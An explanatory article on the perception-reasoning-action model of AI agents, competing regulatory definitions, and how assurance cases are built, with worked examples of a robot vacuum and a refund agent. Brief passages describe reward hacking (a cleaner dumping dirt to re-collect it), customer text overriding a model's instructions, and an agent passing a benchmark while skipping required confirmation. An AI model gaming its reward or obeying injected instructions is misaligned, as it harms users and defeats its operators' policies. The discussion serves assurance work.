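# The perception-reasoning-action model of AI agents in assurance

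## What the model says and what assurance is

In the perception-reasoning-action model, an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data about its surroundings, interprets the data, reasons about what to do and acts toward a goal. It then repeats these steps in surroundings that its action may have changed. *A definition of AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, contains a much-used statement of the model. The paper defines AI systems as human-designed systems that, given a complex goal, perceive their environment, interpret the data they collect, reason on the knowledge they draw from it and decide on the best action. "Perceive" here does not imply that the system has a mind. In a later wording, reproduced in Inria Learning Lab's *What is the definition of AI*, the systems perceive "through data acquisition". Other bodies have defined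 AI in competing ways.

The experts expanded a shorter definition from the Commission, which had described AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. They split "analyse" into perceiving, interpreting, reasoning and deciding, partly so that people outside the field could follow the ethics guidelines and policy recommendations they were preparing. They called their own account "a very crude oversimplification of the state of the art".

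### The floor-cleaning system

The group explained the model with a system that cleans the floor of a room when it is dirty. A camera takes a picture, which reaches the software as a sequence of 0s and 1s. The software first turns this sequence into a fact it can use, namely whether the floor is dirty or clean. It then works out which action best serves the goal, which is to clean if the floor is dirty and to stay still otherwise. To clean, the system sends a signal that switches on a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum changes the floor, so the next picture may differ from the last.

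The field calls the whole arrangement an agent, meaning a system that takes in information about its environment and acts on that environment toward a goal. Here the environment is the room. The camera is a sensor, which takes in data, and the vacuum is an actuator, which the agent uses to change something. Neither has to be a physical device. The group listed a website as an example of a sensor and allowed for actuators that consist of software. The agent's world model, its current representation of the environment, is just the fact "dirty" or "clean". The repeated cycle is the loop, and each function within it (sensing, understanding, deciding, acting) is a stage. The group counted three capabilities, not four, because it included interpreting the picture in the reasoning module.

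Feedback closes the cycle. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control engineering textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of systems connected so that each influences the other. Thermostats and cruise control work this way. A cleaner that ran for ten minutes every morning, whatever its camera showed, would have no feedback, which engineers call an open loop. In a closed loop, the cleaner can correct its own misses because they show up in the next picture. But feedback can also make a system unstable and carry sensor noise into its behaviour. If the vacuum left a damp streak and the software mistook damp streaks for dirt, the cleaner would go over the same square metre until its battery ran out, even if it had passed every test on photographs of dry floors.

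Software usually tells a dirty floor from a clean one through machine learning, a family of methods by which a system derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that somebody wrote. In the group's illustration, developers give the system many pictures of floors, each labelled with the right answer. Training adjusts the connections inside a neural network until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible, and the developers then test it on new pictures. Some percentage of error always remains. Vouching for the cleaner is difficult because the step from picture to "dirty" has no written rule to inspect, only a record of how often it came out right. The group also described learning systems that use the new state of the environment to assess their last action and then alter their own rules. The software in a cleaner of that kind may change after somebody has examined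 it.

The group traced its account to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The book's chapter *Intelligent Agents* also describes a cleaner, which works in a world of two squares. The agent senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. Its rule is to suck up dirt if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

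According to Russell and Norvig, whether that agent is good depends on how it is scored, what it can perceive and how its environment behaves. If it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, clean squares stay clean, and it correctly perceives its position and any dirt there, no other agent can be expected to do better. If each move also loses a point, the same agent loses about half its score because it keeps moving back and forth after the floor is clean. An agent that stops for good once both squares are clean would not work well either if dirt can return.

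The goal matters just as much. If the designer rewards the agent for the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, the agent can earn the highest score by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again, even if its sensor, software and motor all work perfectly.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Assurance concerns whether anyone should rely on such a machine. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, uses the same definition when it assures AI (Hafver, 2025, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*). Under this definition, people can assure a claim about a floor cleaner but not the floor cleaner itself.

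The confidence also has to be justified. People may trust a machine that does not deserve it. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), calls this misplaced trust. CDEI borrowed the idea of three parties from accounting. One party is responsible for the thing being examined, another, the assessor, examines it, and the third relies on the assessor's conclusion.

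On 3 January 2015, in Changwon, South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked up the hair of a 52-year-old woman asleep on her floor. According to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), two paramedics had to get her hair out of the nozzle, and she lost several strands but escaped serious injury. The machine had apparently mistaken the hair for dust, according to The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner*.

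ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards, use a narrower definition. In his chapter of the *STPA Handbook*, John Thomas reserves the word for a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. This definition directs designers toward things they can control. Here they can control when the suction runs but not where people sleep, so the hazard is suction running within reach of somebody's hair.

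One possible claim, with invented numbers, is that over five years of use in the lit rooms of private homes, the suction runs within 30 centimetres of a person's head in no more than one cleaning run in a million. This has the parts that ISO/IEC/IEEE list for a claim: a property (the distance between running suction and the nearest head), a limit on its value, a limit on how often the value may fall outside that limit, a duration, and the conditions under which all this applies. The claim "The cleaner is safe around people" has almost none of these parts, and it would be hard to say what test result could prove it false.

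Evidence is the data that bear on the claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones. One way to divide it is by the stages of the loop. The camera must take a picture in which a person on the floor is visible. The software must recognise the person. The decision rule must keep the suction off whenever the software has recognised someone, and the motor must stop soon enough after the signal. These smaller claims need different kinds of evidence: measurements of the camera in different light, trials on pictures of people lying on carpets and tiles, an inspection of the code, and timing how quickly the motor stops. Another claim, which belongs to no single stage, is that the camera takes pictures often enough that nobody can lie down after one picture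 and be within reach of the nozzle before the next.

Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) summarises Goal Structuring Notation, a notation for these diagrams. In it, a claim is called a "goal", a "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a piece of evidence is called a "solution". Assumptions are drawn at the side, attached to whatever depends on them.

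An assurance argument can depend heavily on its assumptions. Testing the cleaner's claim directly would take about three million runs without a violation to give 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in no more than one run in a million. Suppose that people lie on the floor in at most one run in a thousand. The claim then holds if the cleaner gets too close in no more than one in a thousand encounters with somebody lying there, and about three thousand staged encounters without a violation would support that at the same level of confidence. This thousandfold reduction in testing depends entirely on the assumption about how often people lie on the floor. In South Korea, as TimesLIVE noted, sitting and sleeping on the floor is common. If somebody is lying there in one run in ten, the same three thousand trials support a limit of only one violation in ten thousand runs, which is a hundred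 times the rate the claim allows.

ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The cleaner's argument is still valid in Changwon, but it is not sound. Printing in the manual that the floor must be empty would not excuse the maker, because ISO/IEC ask those who write safety standards to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour.

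Adding evidence does not always help either. A maker might fit a second camera and count the tests of both as independent support, even though a dark room would blind both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI with bodies, cautions against combining evidence without accounting for such common causes of failure. It also extends the list of things a top-level claim should specify to include the model version, the tools the system can use and the structure of authority around it.

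An assurance case is an auditable document that sets out a claim, an argument and evidence. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim concerns safety. It gives a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition is close to the one in BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of Britain's national standards body. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, recorded in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), leaves out "acceptably" but requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". "Acceptably" is worth keeping because ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and they reject the popular idea that a safe thing is free of every hazard.

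Assurance cases are well established outside AI. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare among the industries that use them. The claim does not have to be about safety. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the same structure to a digital twin of the UK's en route airspace, a computer model that uses AI, to justify the twin's accuracy and its fidelity to the real airspace.

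### Why an assessor wants a model first

An assessor who starts by collecting test results may collect the wrong ones. In STPA, analysts first name the losses and hazards that concern them, then draw the system as a set of feedback loops, and only then look for causes. Thomas observes that the drawing alone can make flaws "painfully obvious", such as a controller that issues commands without the feedback it needs to choose safe ones. The Expert Group's cleaner is an example. Its world model represents only "dirty" and "clean", so it must classify a sleeping woman's hair as one or the other, and no decision rule later in the loop can protect her. The maker could accurately report that the software tells dirt from clean floor 99.9 per cent of the time, but that result could have no bearing on the hazard. Hafver draws a related distinction between testing the AI and testing the system that contains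 it.

The drawing can be wrong. The explanation that the Changwon machine mistook hair for dust holds only if the machine checks for dust before it sucks. A vacuum that runs its suction wherever it drives would have done the same thing without making any judgement. Better training pictures might fix the first machine but would not help the second, so an assessor has to check the model against the device before relying on it. Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", and Thomas is similarly careful about his loops. An arrow from the decision to the vacuum means that the designers have provided a way to send the signal, not that the signal will arrive or that the motor will respond.

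His diagrams also show functions rather than physical parts, and the stages of the loop are functions in the same sense. Components are the parts engineers build the system from, such as a camera, a motor or a trained network. A stage may depend on several components, some of which also serve other stages, so an assessor who has tested every component may still have left a stage untested.

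## Which systems count as agents

Robotic vacuum cleaners are easy to classify as agents. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview from the research lab of France's data protection authority, lists them among the early AI agents. Many other systems are harder to classify, partly because standards bodies and lawmakers use two terms, "AI system" and "AI agent", whose meanings overlap but differ. They define an AI system mostly by its outputs and an AI agent by its actions.

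### AI systems

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines both "AI system" and "AI agent". An AI system is an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people have defined. An AI agent is an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and takes actions to achieve "its goals". The agent definition adds sensing and acting, but omits outputs and the requirement that people define the objectives. The wording does not make every AI agent an AI system. "Automated" means only that the entity works without human intervention under specified conditions, so an agent need not learn or use any particular technique.

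The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD's *What is AI?* marks the changes that member countries made to the definition in 2023. They deleted "human-defined" before "objectives", added "content" to the outputs, and replaced a system that "makes" predictions with one that "infers" how to generate them. Deleting "human-defined" suits language models, because they pick up objectives from their training data that their engineers may not know about.

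Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act keeps most of this wording but makes autonomy part of the definition itself. The OECD says only in a separate sentence that systems vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system must have some autonomy to meet the Act's definition. Even a system that waits for somebody to type an input has enough, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. The definition does not require systems to adapt after deployment.

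Under the Act, hard cases are decided by whether the system infers. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined to execute operations automatically. On that basis, the Commission's guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheets, database searches and a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. They also exclude a chess program that looks ahead with the minimax algorithm, which assumes the best reply from each side, and scores positions with a formula that requires no learning from data. Yet the OECD uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which worked in much that way, as an example of an AI system that reasons. Two definitions with nearly the same wording therefore classify the same kind of program differently. The guidelines also seem inconsistent, since they count "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI. They are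 not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### AI agents and agentic AI

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), a working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the OECD, distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI". According to the OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, uses tools "as needed" to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs and contexts. Agentic AI, in the same summary, generally means several coordinated agents that divide a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

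The OECD's definition of an agent adds tool use and adaptation to ISO/IEC's, but neither is a firm requirement. An agent has to use tools only "as needed", so one that needs none still meets the condition, and "adapts" could mean learning or just responding differently to different inputs.

Aranda and Sugimoto compared 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. An assessor who based a list of stages on those definitions could easily leave out sensing.

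The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states, "There is no consensus on what defines an AI agent," and describes common features instead of choosing a definition. Agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, toward a user-defined goal. This description adds planning and multiple steps to the earlier definitions, omits sensing, and again has a person set the goal. Under IMDA's framework, a single agent can be an agentic AI system, whereas the OECD's definition of agentic AI generally requires several.

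The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reports broad agreement that an agent must process input from its environment and execute actions that may affect it, such as function calls, which trigger operations in other software. The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that these definitions might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The Commission's position is more convincing, because the Act's phrase "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" describes an automatic payment quite well. But the phrase also describes a spam filter, so the definition covers agents without distinguishing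 them from other systems.

Some regulators narrow the term by technology. Darous quotes a definition from Spain's data protection authority that requires an AI agent to use language models, which would exclude robot vacuums that run on simpler software. IMDA also focuses on agents built on generative models but acknowledges that other agents follow fixed rules.

### Five test cases

The differences are easier to see in particular systems:

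- A thermostat turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C.
- A spam filter, trained on labelled emails, moves suspected spam to a junk folder.
- A tumour classifier takes a scan and shows a radiologist the probability of cancer. It does nothing else.
- A chatbot answers typed questions with text and has no tools.
- A language model reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy and can issue a refund without an employee's approval.

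"Unclear" in the table means that the wording supports either answer.

| Definition | Thermostat | Spam filter | Tumour classifier | Chatbot without tools | Model that issues refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (ISO/IEC) | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI system (OECD) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI system (AI Act) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent (ISO/IEC) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
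| AI agent (OECD) | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| AI agent (IMDA) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agentic AI (OECD) | No | No | No | No | No, it works alone |

The definitions disagree most about the thermostat. It senses the temperature, responds and acts, which is all the ISO/IEC definition of an agent requires. Under the AI Act it is not an AI system, because its maker wrote the rule it follows. A thermostat that learned the household's habits could fall under the Act, even if it controlled the same boiler. The OECD's position is less certain. It accepts systems that people build by hand, and one of its examples is a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop", which has the same form as the thermostat's rule. However, according to PPC Land, Aranda and Sugimoto use the thermostat as an example of something that operates independently but cannot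 reason about goals.

The spam filter and the classifier are clearly AI systems under the Act, since the Commission lists spam detection and diagnosis from medical images as examples. A very simple classifier may not qualify, however, because the guidelines exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could achieve. Whether the law covers a system therefore depends partly on how hard its problem is.

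Whether the classifier and the chatbot are agents depends on what counts as an action. Under a note in ISO/IEC's standard, actions can be "physical or cognitive" and include creating predictions. On that reading, computing the probability of cancer is an action, and nearly any program that processes input for a purpose is an agent. If an action must change something beyond the program's own output, neither system is an agent.

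Suppose the chatbot's owner lets it search the web. IMDA gives web searching as an example of taking action. Darous puts the boundary at changing the state of the environment, which a search does not normally do. IMDA's wider reading is safer for an assessor here, because a search query can send a customer's private details outside the company.

### Whether a recommendation is an action

What counts as the tumour classifier's action determines whether the radiologist belongs to the system under assessment. If the action is producing the score, the radiologist is part of the system's environment. If the action is sending the patient for a biopsy, the classifier cannot perform it alone, so the assessed system has to include the radiologist.

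The two choices can lead to very different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier misses 5 tumours in 100 and the radiologist, working alone, misses 10. She could examine every scan before seeing the classifier's score, and order further tests whenever she or the classifier flags a possible cancer. If their misses are independent, together they miss one tumour in 200, though with more false alarms. If instead she has got used to following the score, they miss 5 in 100, the same as the classifier alone. An assessor who examines only the classifier will report a 5 per cent miss rate in both cases. One who includes the radiologist needs to know when she sees the score and how often she overrules it.

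A model can also become part of an agent without being changed. The European Commission notes that recommendations become decisions when a system applies them automatically. If a hospital sets its records software to close the file on every scan that the classifier scores below 2 per cent, the classifier and the records software together form a system that acts. An assessor therefore has to find out what happens to a model's output to tell whether the model is part of an agent.

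Human approval does not necessarily stop a system from counting as an agent. IMDA includes agents whose every action a human reviews and approves. The radiologist may be formally in charge but have only twenty seconds for each scan. The safety case should state whether the assessor treats her as part of the system. If so, the case needs evidence about her work; otherwise, it needs to state an assumption about how she uses the score, and somebody has to check that the assumption holds in the hospital.

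### Are the definitions technically inaccurate?

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) checked eleven definitions against the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI, and found technical faults in every definition. Most of the definitions came from public bodies, including the EU, the OECD and G7, the US standards institute NIST and Britain's data protection regulator. One came from an academic working paper and another from a Bank of Singapore press release.

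Osmond and Jego first object that words such as "reason", "plan" and "decide" attribute human thought to software that predicts tokens (fragments of text). But these words can name functions, as "perceive" does in the Expert Group's definition. ISO/IEC say they do not intend to anthropomorphise, and specify that "knowledge" in their standard does not imply understanding. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition has agents "perceiving context" and "planning", so they evidently need such words too.

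They argue more convincingly that such language can distract regulators from tools and permissions, which determine what an agent can do. The refund model, for example, cannot empty an account it cannot access. However, they judged Singapore by its general AI framework from 2020. IMDA makes the same point in its newer framework, where an agent's action-space (the range of actions it can take) depends on its tools and its permissions to use them.

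Osmond and Jego go too far when they describe an agent's behaviour as "strictly bounded" by its permissions and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. A payment limit in the bank's software can stop a refund, but an instruction to the model may fail, for instance when a customer's message contains text that overrides it. Elsewhere they dismiss a proposal to make agents check their own legality as "merely advanced prompt engineering", which hardly fits with treating a prompt as a strict limit.

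They also object to the European Data Protection Supervisor's use of "agentic AI" only for groups of agents. The OECD paper, which they did not examine, uses the term in much the same way. This is harmless as vocabulary, since the OECD calls a single system an "AI agent". It would be harmful in a rule that applied only to agentic AI, because the rule would leave out single agents, and one refund model with access to the payment system can lose more money than ten agents that only exchange messages.

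Osmond and Jego's objection to "levels of autonomy" rests on a real difference in how chatbots and agents are built. A chatbot produces an answer and stops, while an agent runs in a loop: software executes the model's request, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. Autonomy can still vary by degree within that loop, although Osmond and Jego conclude that it is a matter of structure and not of degree. A shop could run the same refund model in the same loop and require approval for every refund, only for refunds above €100, or for none. That choice affects how much harm a mistake can do before anyone notices. The objection does show that the AI Act's phrase cannot distinguish agents from other systems. The Act's definition was never meant to do that, so this is more a limit on its usefulness for assessing agents than a technical error.

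The last charge concerns learning and memory. The government of New South Wales describes agents as adapting continuously through learning. Osmond and Jego reply that the weights (internal numerical settings) of the models in standard agents do not change in use, and that "memory" is stored text that software inserts into later prompts. They are right about the weights, but wrong to infer that "the system has not changed at all" when the system includes its memory. If the refund model saves a note that customers who mention a lawyer should get their money back at once, it may treat the next such customer differently. The OECD warns that adaptation after deployment can invalidate earlier assurances about performance and safety. The same problem arises here even though the weights are unchanged, because tests that the shop ran before the model saved the note may no longer predict whom it will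 refund.

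## The stages of the loop

Safety engineers at the University of York describe autonomous systems, from fruit-picking robots to ships, as repeating a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines each stage by what it produces.

Sensing produces a representation of properties of the environment, called sensed properties, such as the air pressure measured by a barometer. Understanding analyses the sensed properties to produce more abstract derived properties. An aircraft can derive its altitude from air pressure because pressure falls with height, but the calculation has to allow for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. Sensed and derived properties together form the world model. Deciding selects a course of action that serves the system's purpose. Acting results in behaviour that somebody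 outside the system could observe, such as moving, picking a raspberry or switching on navigation lights. The action may change the system itself as well as its environment.

A derived property can be wrong even when the sensed property it is based on is correct. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about one hectopascal for every eight metres of height. Suppose a drone's software assumes a sea-level pressure of 1,013 hectopascals and its barometer reads 1,001. The software will calculate a height of about 96 metres. If a storm has lowered the sea-level pressure to 1,003, the drone is actually at about 16 metres and may hit a tree. A laboratory test of the barometer would not reveal this error, because the barometer is working correctly.

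Where sensing ends depends on what the assessor treats as the system. Altitude is a sensed property for a company that buys a sealed altimeter, because the company receives it as a reading, but the altimeter's maker has to treat it as derived. Either approach works as long as someone examines the weather correction.

A world model is also hard to evaluate without knowing what it is for. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of an AI textbook, questions whether any description of the world is independent of what an agent does with it. A raspberry picker needs to represent which berries are ripe, while a robot that sprays the same plants needs to represent which leaves are diseased. An accurate model for one task could be useless for the other.

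### The loop in notation

Four equations can represent the cycle. At step *t*, let sₜ be the state of the environment and of the agent's body, oₜ the observation, mₜ the world model and aₜ the action. Let g be the goal.

- Sensing: oₜ = sense(sₜ)
- Understanding: mₜ = understand(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)
- Deciding: aₜ = decide(mₜ, g)
- Acting: sₜ₊₁ = act(sₜ, aₜ)

The decision equation contains the world model but not the state, so better decision software would not save the drone in the storm. McDermid and colleagues therefore look for errors in the world model separately from decisions that would be bad even if the world model were perfect.

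The equation for understanding includes the previous world model, mₜ₋₁, because one observation is often not enough. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a history of robot control software, describes robots that steer by ultrasound and keep little or no memory. A smooth wall can reflect the sound away from the sensor, so the wall disappears from the readings and the robot drives into it. A robot that remembered the wall from a moment earlier could conclude that it was probably still there.

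Memory can also go out of date if the world changes while the agent is planning. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which a robot makes a wrong turn and somebody has to chase it to press its emergency stop button.

The notation simplifies the loop in two ways. Weather and other people also change the state, so sₜ₊₁ depends on more than the agent's action. The stages can also overlap, although the equations show them in sequence. In the three-layer designs that the textbook chapter *Autonomous Systems Architectures* describes, a robot can keep sensing while a slower process is still planning.

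### Other ways to divide the loop

McDermid and colleagues call their cycle "broadly equivalent" to two others, observe-orient-decide-act and monitor-analyse-plan-execute. An older cycle, sense-plan-act, dominated robotics until the mid-1980s. All four describe the same process but divide it into different stages.

| Loop | Sensing | Understanding | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-understand-decide-act | Sense | Understand | Decide | Act |
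| Sense-plan-act | Sense | Sense | Plan | Act |
| Observe-orient-decide-act | Observe | Orient | Decide, or skip this step | Act |
| Monitor-analyse-plan-execute | Monitor | Monitor and analyse | Analyse (whether to act) and plan (how) | Execute |

In sense-plan-act, as Gat defines it, the sensing system turns raw sensor data into a world model. Sensing and understanding are therefore one stage, so an engineer using this loop would record the drone's false altitude as a sensing fault, even though its barometer was accurate. The loop separates planning from execution more sharply. The planner finishes a whole plan, and the robot then carries it out much as a computer runs a program, with no information flowing back to the planner during execution.

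John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed observe-orient-decide-act for fighter pilots. In his diagram in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation includes previous experiences and cultural traditions as well as new information. The loop therefore covers what an agent brings to a situation, which the York definition of understanding does not mention. What a learned system brings includes its training data. Boyd's diagram also has arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" running from orientation straight to action. A pilot can swerve without making a separate decision, and a car can brake in the same way if its software does so whenever an object is too close. An assessor who examined only the car's route planner would miss this behaviour.

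Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, proposed a monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop for computer systems that manage themselves. An "autonomic manager" uses a shared store of knowledge to run the four steps and manage a "managed element", such as a database or a printer. According to IBM's lecture slides *Autonomic Computing* (2004), monitoring collects details and organises them into situations, and analysis determines whether anything needs to change. Monitoring therefore includes some understanding, and analysis includes part of the decision.

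This loop separates deciding whether to act from deciding how to act, which the other loops merge. If a shop's website slows down and its manager software does nothing, an engineer can ask whether the analysis showed no need for a change or the planning produced no suitable one. The loop also separates the manager software from the system it manages. Kephart and Chess expected that this distinction might eventually become "merely conceptual" or "melt away". An assessor would then have no separate manager to test.

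### A language model in the loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reason-and-act pattern, or ReAct, a common way to run a language model in a loop.

At each step, the model receives a record of earlier observations and actions, called the context, and produces either an action or a "thought". An action, such as a web search, goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought is text that might divide a task into parts, extract a fact from a search result or revise a plan. Yao, Zhao and colleagues treat a thought as a special kind of action that leaves the environment unchanged and returns no observation. The software adds the thought to the context, where it can influence the next step.

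In the notation above, the context largely serves as the world model mₜ, though the language model also uses what it learned in training. It both understands and decides by producing more text.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues tested the pattern with PaLM, a long-outdated Google model. They gave it a few worked examples and let it search Wikipedia, then manually sorted a sample of its failures on multi-step questions. In 23 per cent of them, a search had returned nothing useful. Another 47 per cent were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. In most of the rest, the answer was right but did not match the expected wording. The percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the sorting is still useful because a better search tool could fix the first group of failures and would do little for the second.

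The thoughts may not reveal why the agent acted as it did, even though they seem to. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on AlfWorld, a text-based game, and traced its success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the tasks, rather than to the alternation of thoughts with actions or the particular content of the thoughts. Many current models learn to reason during training, without such examples, so the finding may not apply to them. But their reasoning may be harder to inspect. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that the most important steps may be hidden or only partly visible.

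### A refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated web shop. A second language model plays the customer. The agent can read and change the shop's database only through tools, and it must follow a written policy.

One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. An agent could complete the task in the steps below. The last step is not part of the original test, which gives the agent no memory that lasts between conversations.

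1. The customer's message arrives. The software adds it to the context, which already contains the shop's policy and descriptions of the tools.
2. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. The model calls a tool that searches by name and postcode, and the tool returns her customer number.
3. The model calls tools that look up her profile, her order and the available products. The replies show that the shop has delivered the order, that the bottle cost $54.04 and what the cheaper beds and chairs cost.
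4. The model writes a thought: the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. Returning the bottle would save her $54.04, and exchanging the other items would save her $41.64.
5. The model sends her both amounts and asks whether to return the bottle and refund her credit card. She says yes. The policy requires this explicit confirmation before the agent changes the database.
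6. The model calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the card. The shop's software changes the order's status to "return requested".
7. The agent saves a note for later conversations, recording that she has requested the return and can no longer exchange the other items.

The prices in step 3 are sensed properties, and the saving of $41.64 in step 4 is a derived one. The tool calls in steps 2 and 3 are actions in ReAct's terms, but they are part of sensing because they only collect information. The call in step 6 changes the shop's records. Of the shop's fifteen tools, seven can change the database, six only read it, one does arithmetic, and one transfers the customer to a person. The model calls them all the same way, so an assessor can tell sensing from acting only by knowing what each tool does.

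The memory update in step 7 completes the generic loop that Al-Refai and colleagues describe, in which an agent observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory. Saving the note is an action because it changes stored data, and the note becomes part of the agent's world model for the next conversation. "Return requested" does not mean that the shop has paid. If the note says that the customer has received $54.04, the agent may later tell her that the money is in her account, even if every tool works correctly that day.

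Yao, Shinn and colleagues score an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's messages contain the required amounts. They acknowledge that an agent could pass without getting the customer's confirmation. That agent would have broken the policy even though the shop's records were right, and if it skipped confirmation with another customer, it could return something she wanted to keep.

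A failed run needs interpretation too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists misunderstood intentions, policy violations and incomplete transactions among the typical failures in these tasks. The first is a failure of understanding, but an agent could violate a policy either because it misread the policy or because it chose badly after reading it correctly. Sometimes a run fails because the test is faulty. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, the revised version of τ-bench still includes tasks that no agent can solve.

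### Components and stages

The refund agent consists of parts that somebody has to build or buy. IMDA lists eight core components of an agent:

- a model, which processes instructions and generates responses
- instructions, which define the agent's role and limits
- memory, which stores information for the model to use
- planning and reasoning, by which the model works out the steps of a task
- tools, which connect the agent to other systems
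- protocols, which standardise communication with tools and other agents
- controls, such as access limits, automatic guardrails and human approvals
- logging and monitoring, which record what the agent does

Al-Refai and colleagues instead divide an agent's work into ten stages, which they use to work out where safeguards and evidence of trustworthiness belong. They do not expect every agent to have a separate part for each stage. The table applies their stages to the refund. It treats planning and reasoning as part of the model because IMDA describes them as something the model learns to do.

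| Stage | In the refund | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Perception or observation | The customer's message and the tools' replies enter the context | Tools, protocols |
| Reasoning | The model works out that she can return or exchange, but not both | Model, instructions |
| Planning | The model looks up prices before asking her to choose | Model, instructions |
| Tool use | The model calls the lookup and return tools | Model, tools, protocols |
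| Communication or coordination | The model sends her both amounts | Model |
| Memory update | The agent saves a note | Model, memory |
| Validation | She confirms, and the shop's software checks the payment method | Controls, tools |
| Action or execution | The order's status changes to "return requested" | Tools |
| Monitoring or re-evaluation | The model reads the reply to see whether the return went through | Model, logging and monitoring |
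| Audit or logging | The software records each call for later review | Logging and monitoring |

The model contributes to six of the ten stages here. Installing a new version changes only one component, but the assessor may have to repeat the tests of all six stages. Strengthening a single stage can also involve several components. To validate refunds better, the shop might add an approval rule, rewrite the return tool and change the instructions.

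A system can have every component and still skip a stage. The shop's controls might limit which databases the agent can reach but never compare a refund with the policy. Its logging software might record every call in a file that nobody opens. An inventory of components would not reveal either gap.

Both lists mix categories. IMDA calls planning and reasoning a component, although they are functions. The list of stages includes "tool use", which is a means of both observing and acting, so it overlaps with perception and execution. An assessor who tests the return call under "tool use" could easily believe that she has also covered its effect on the order.

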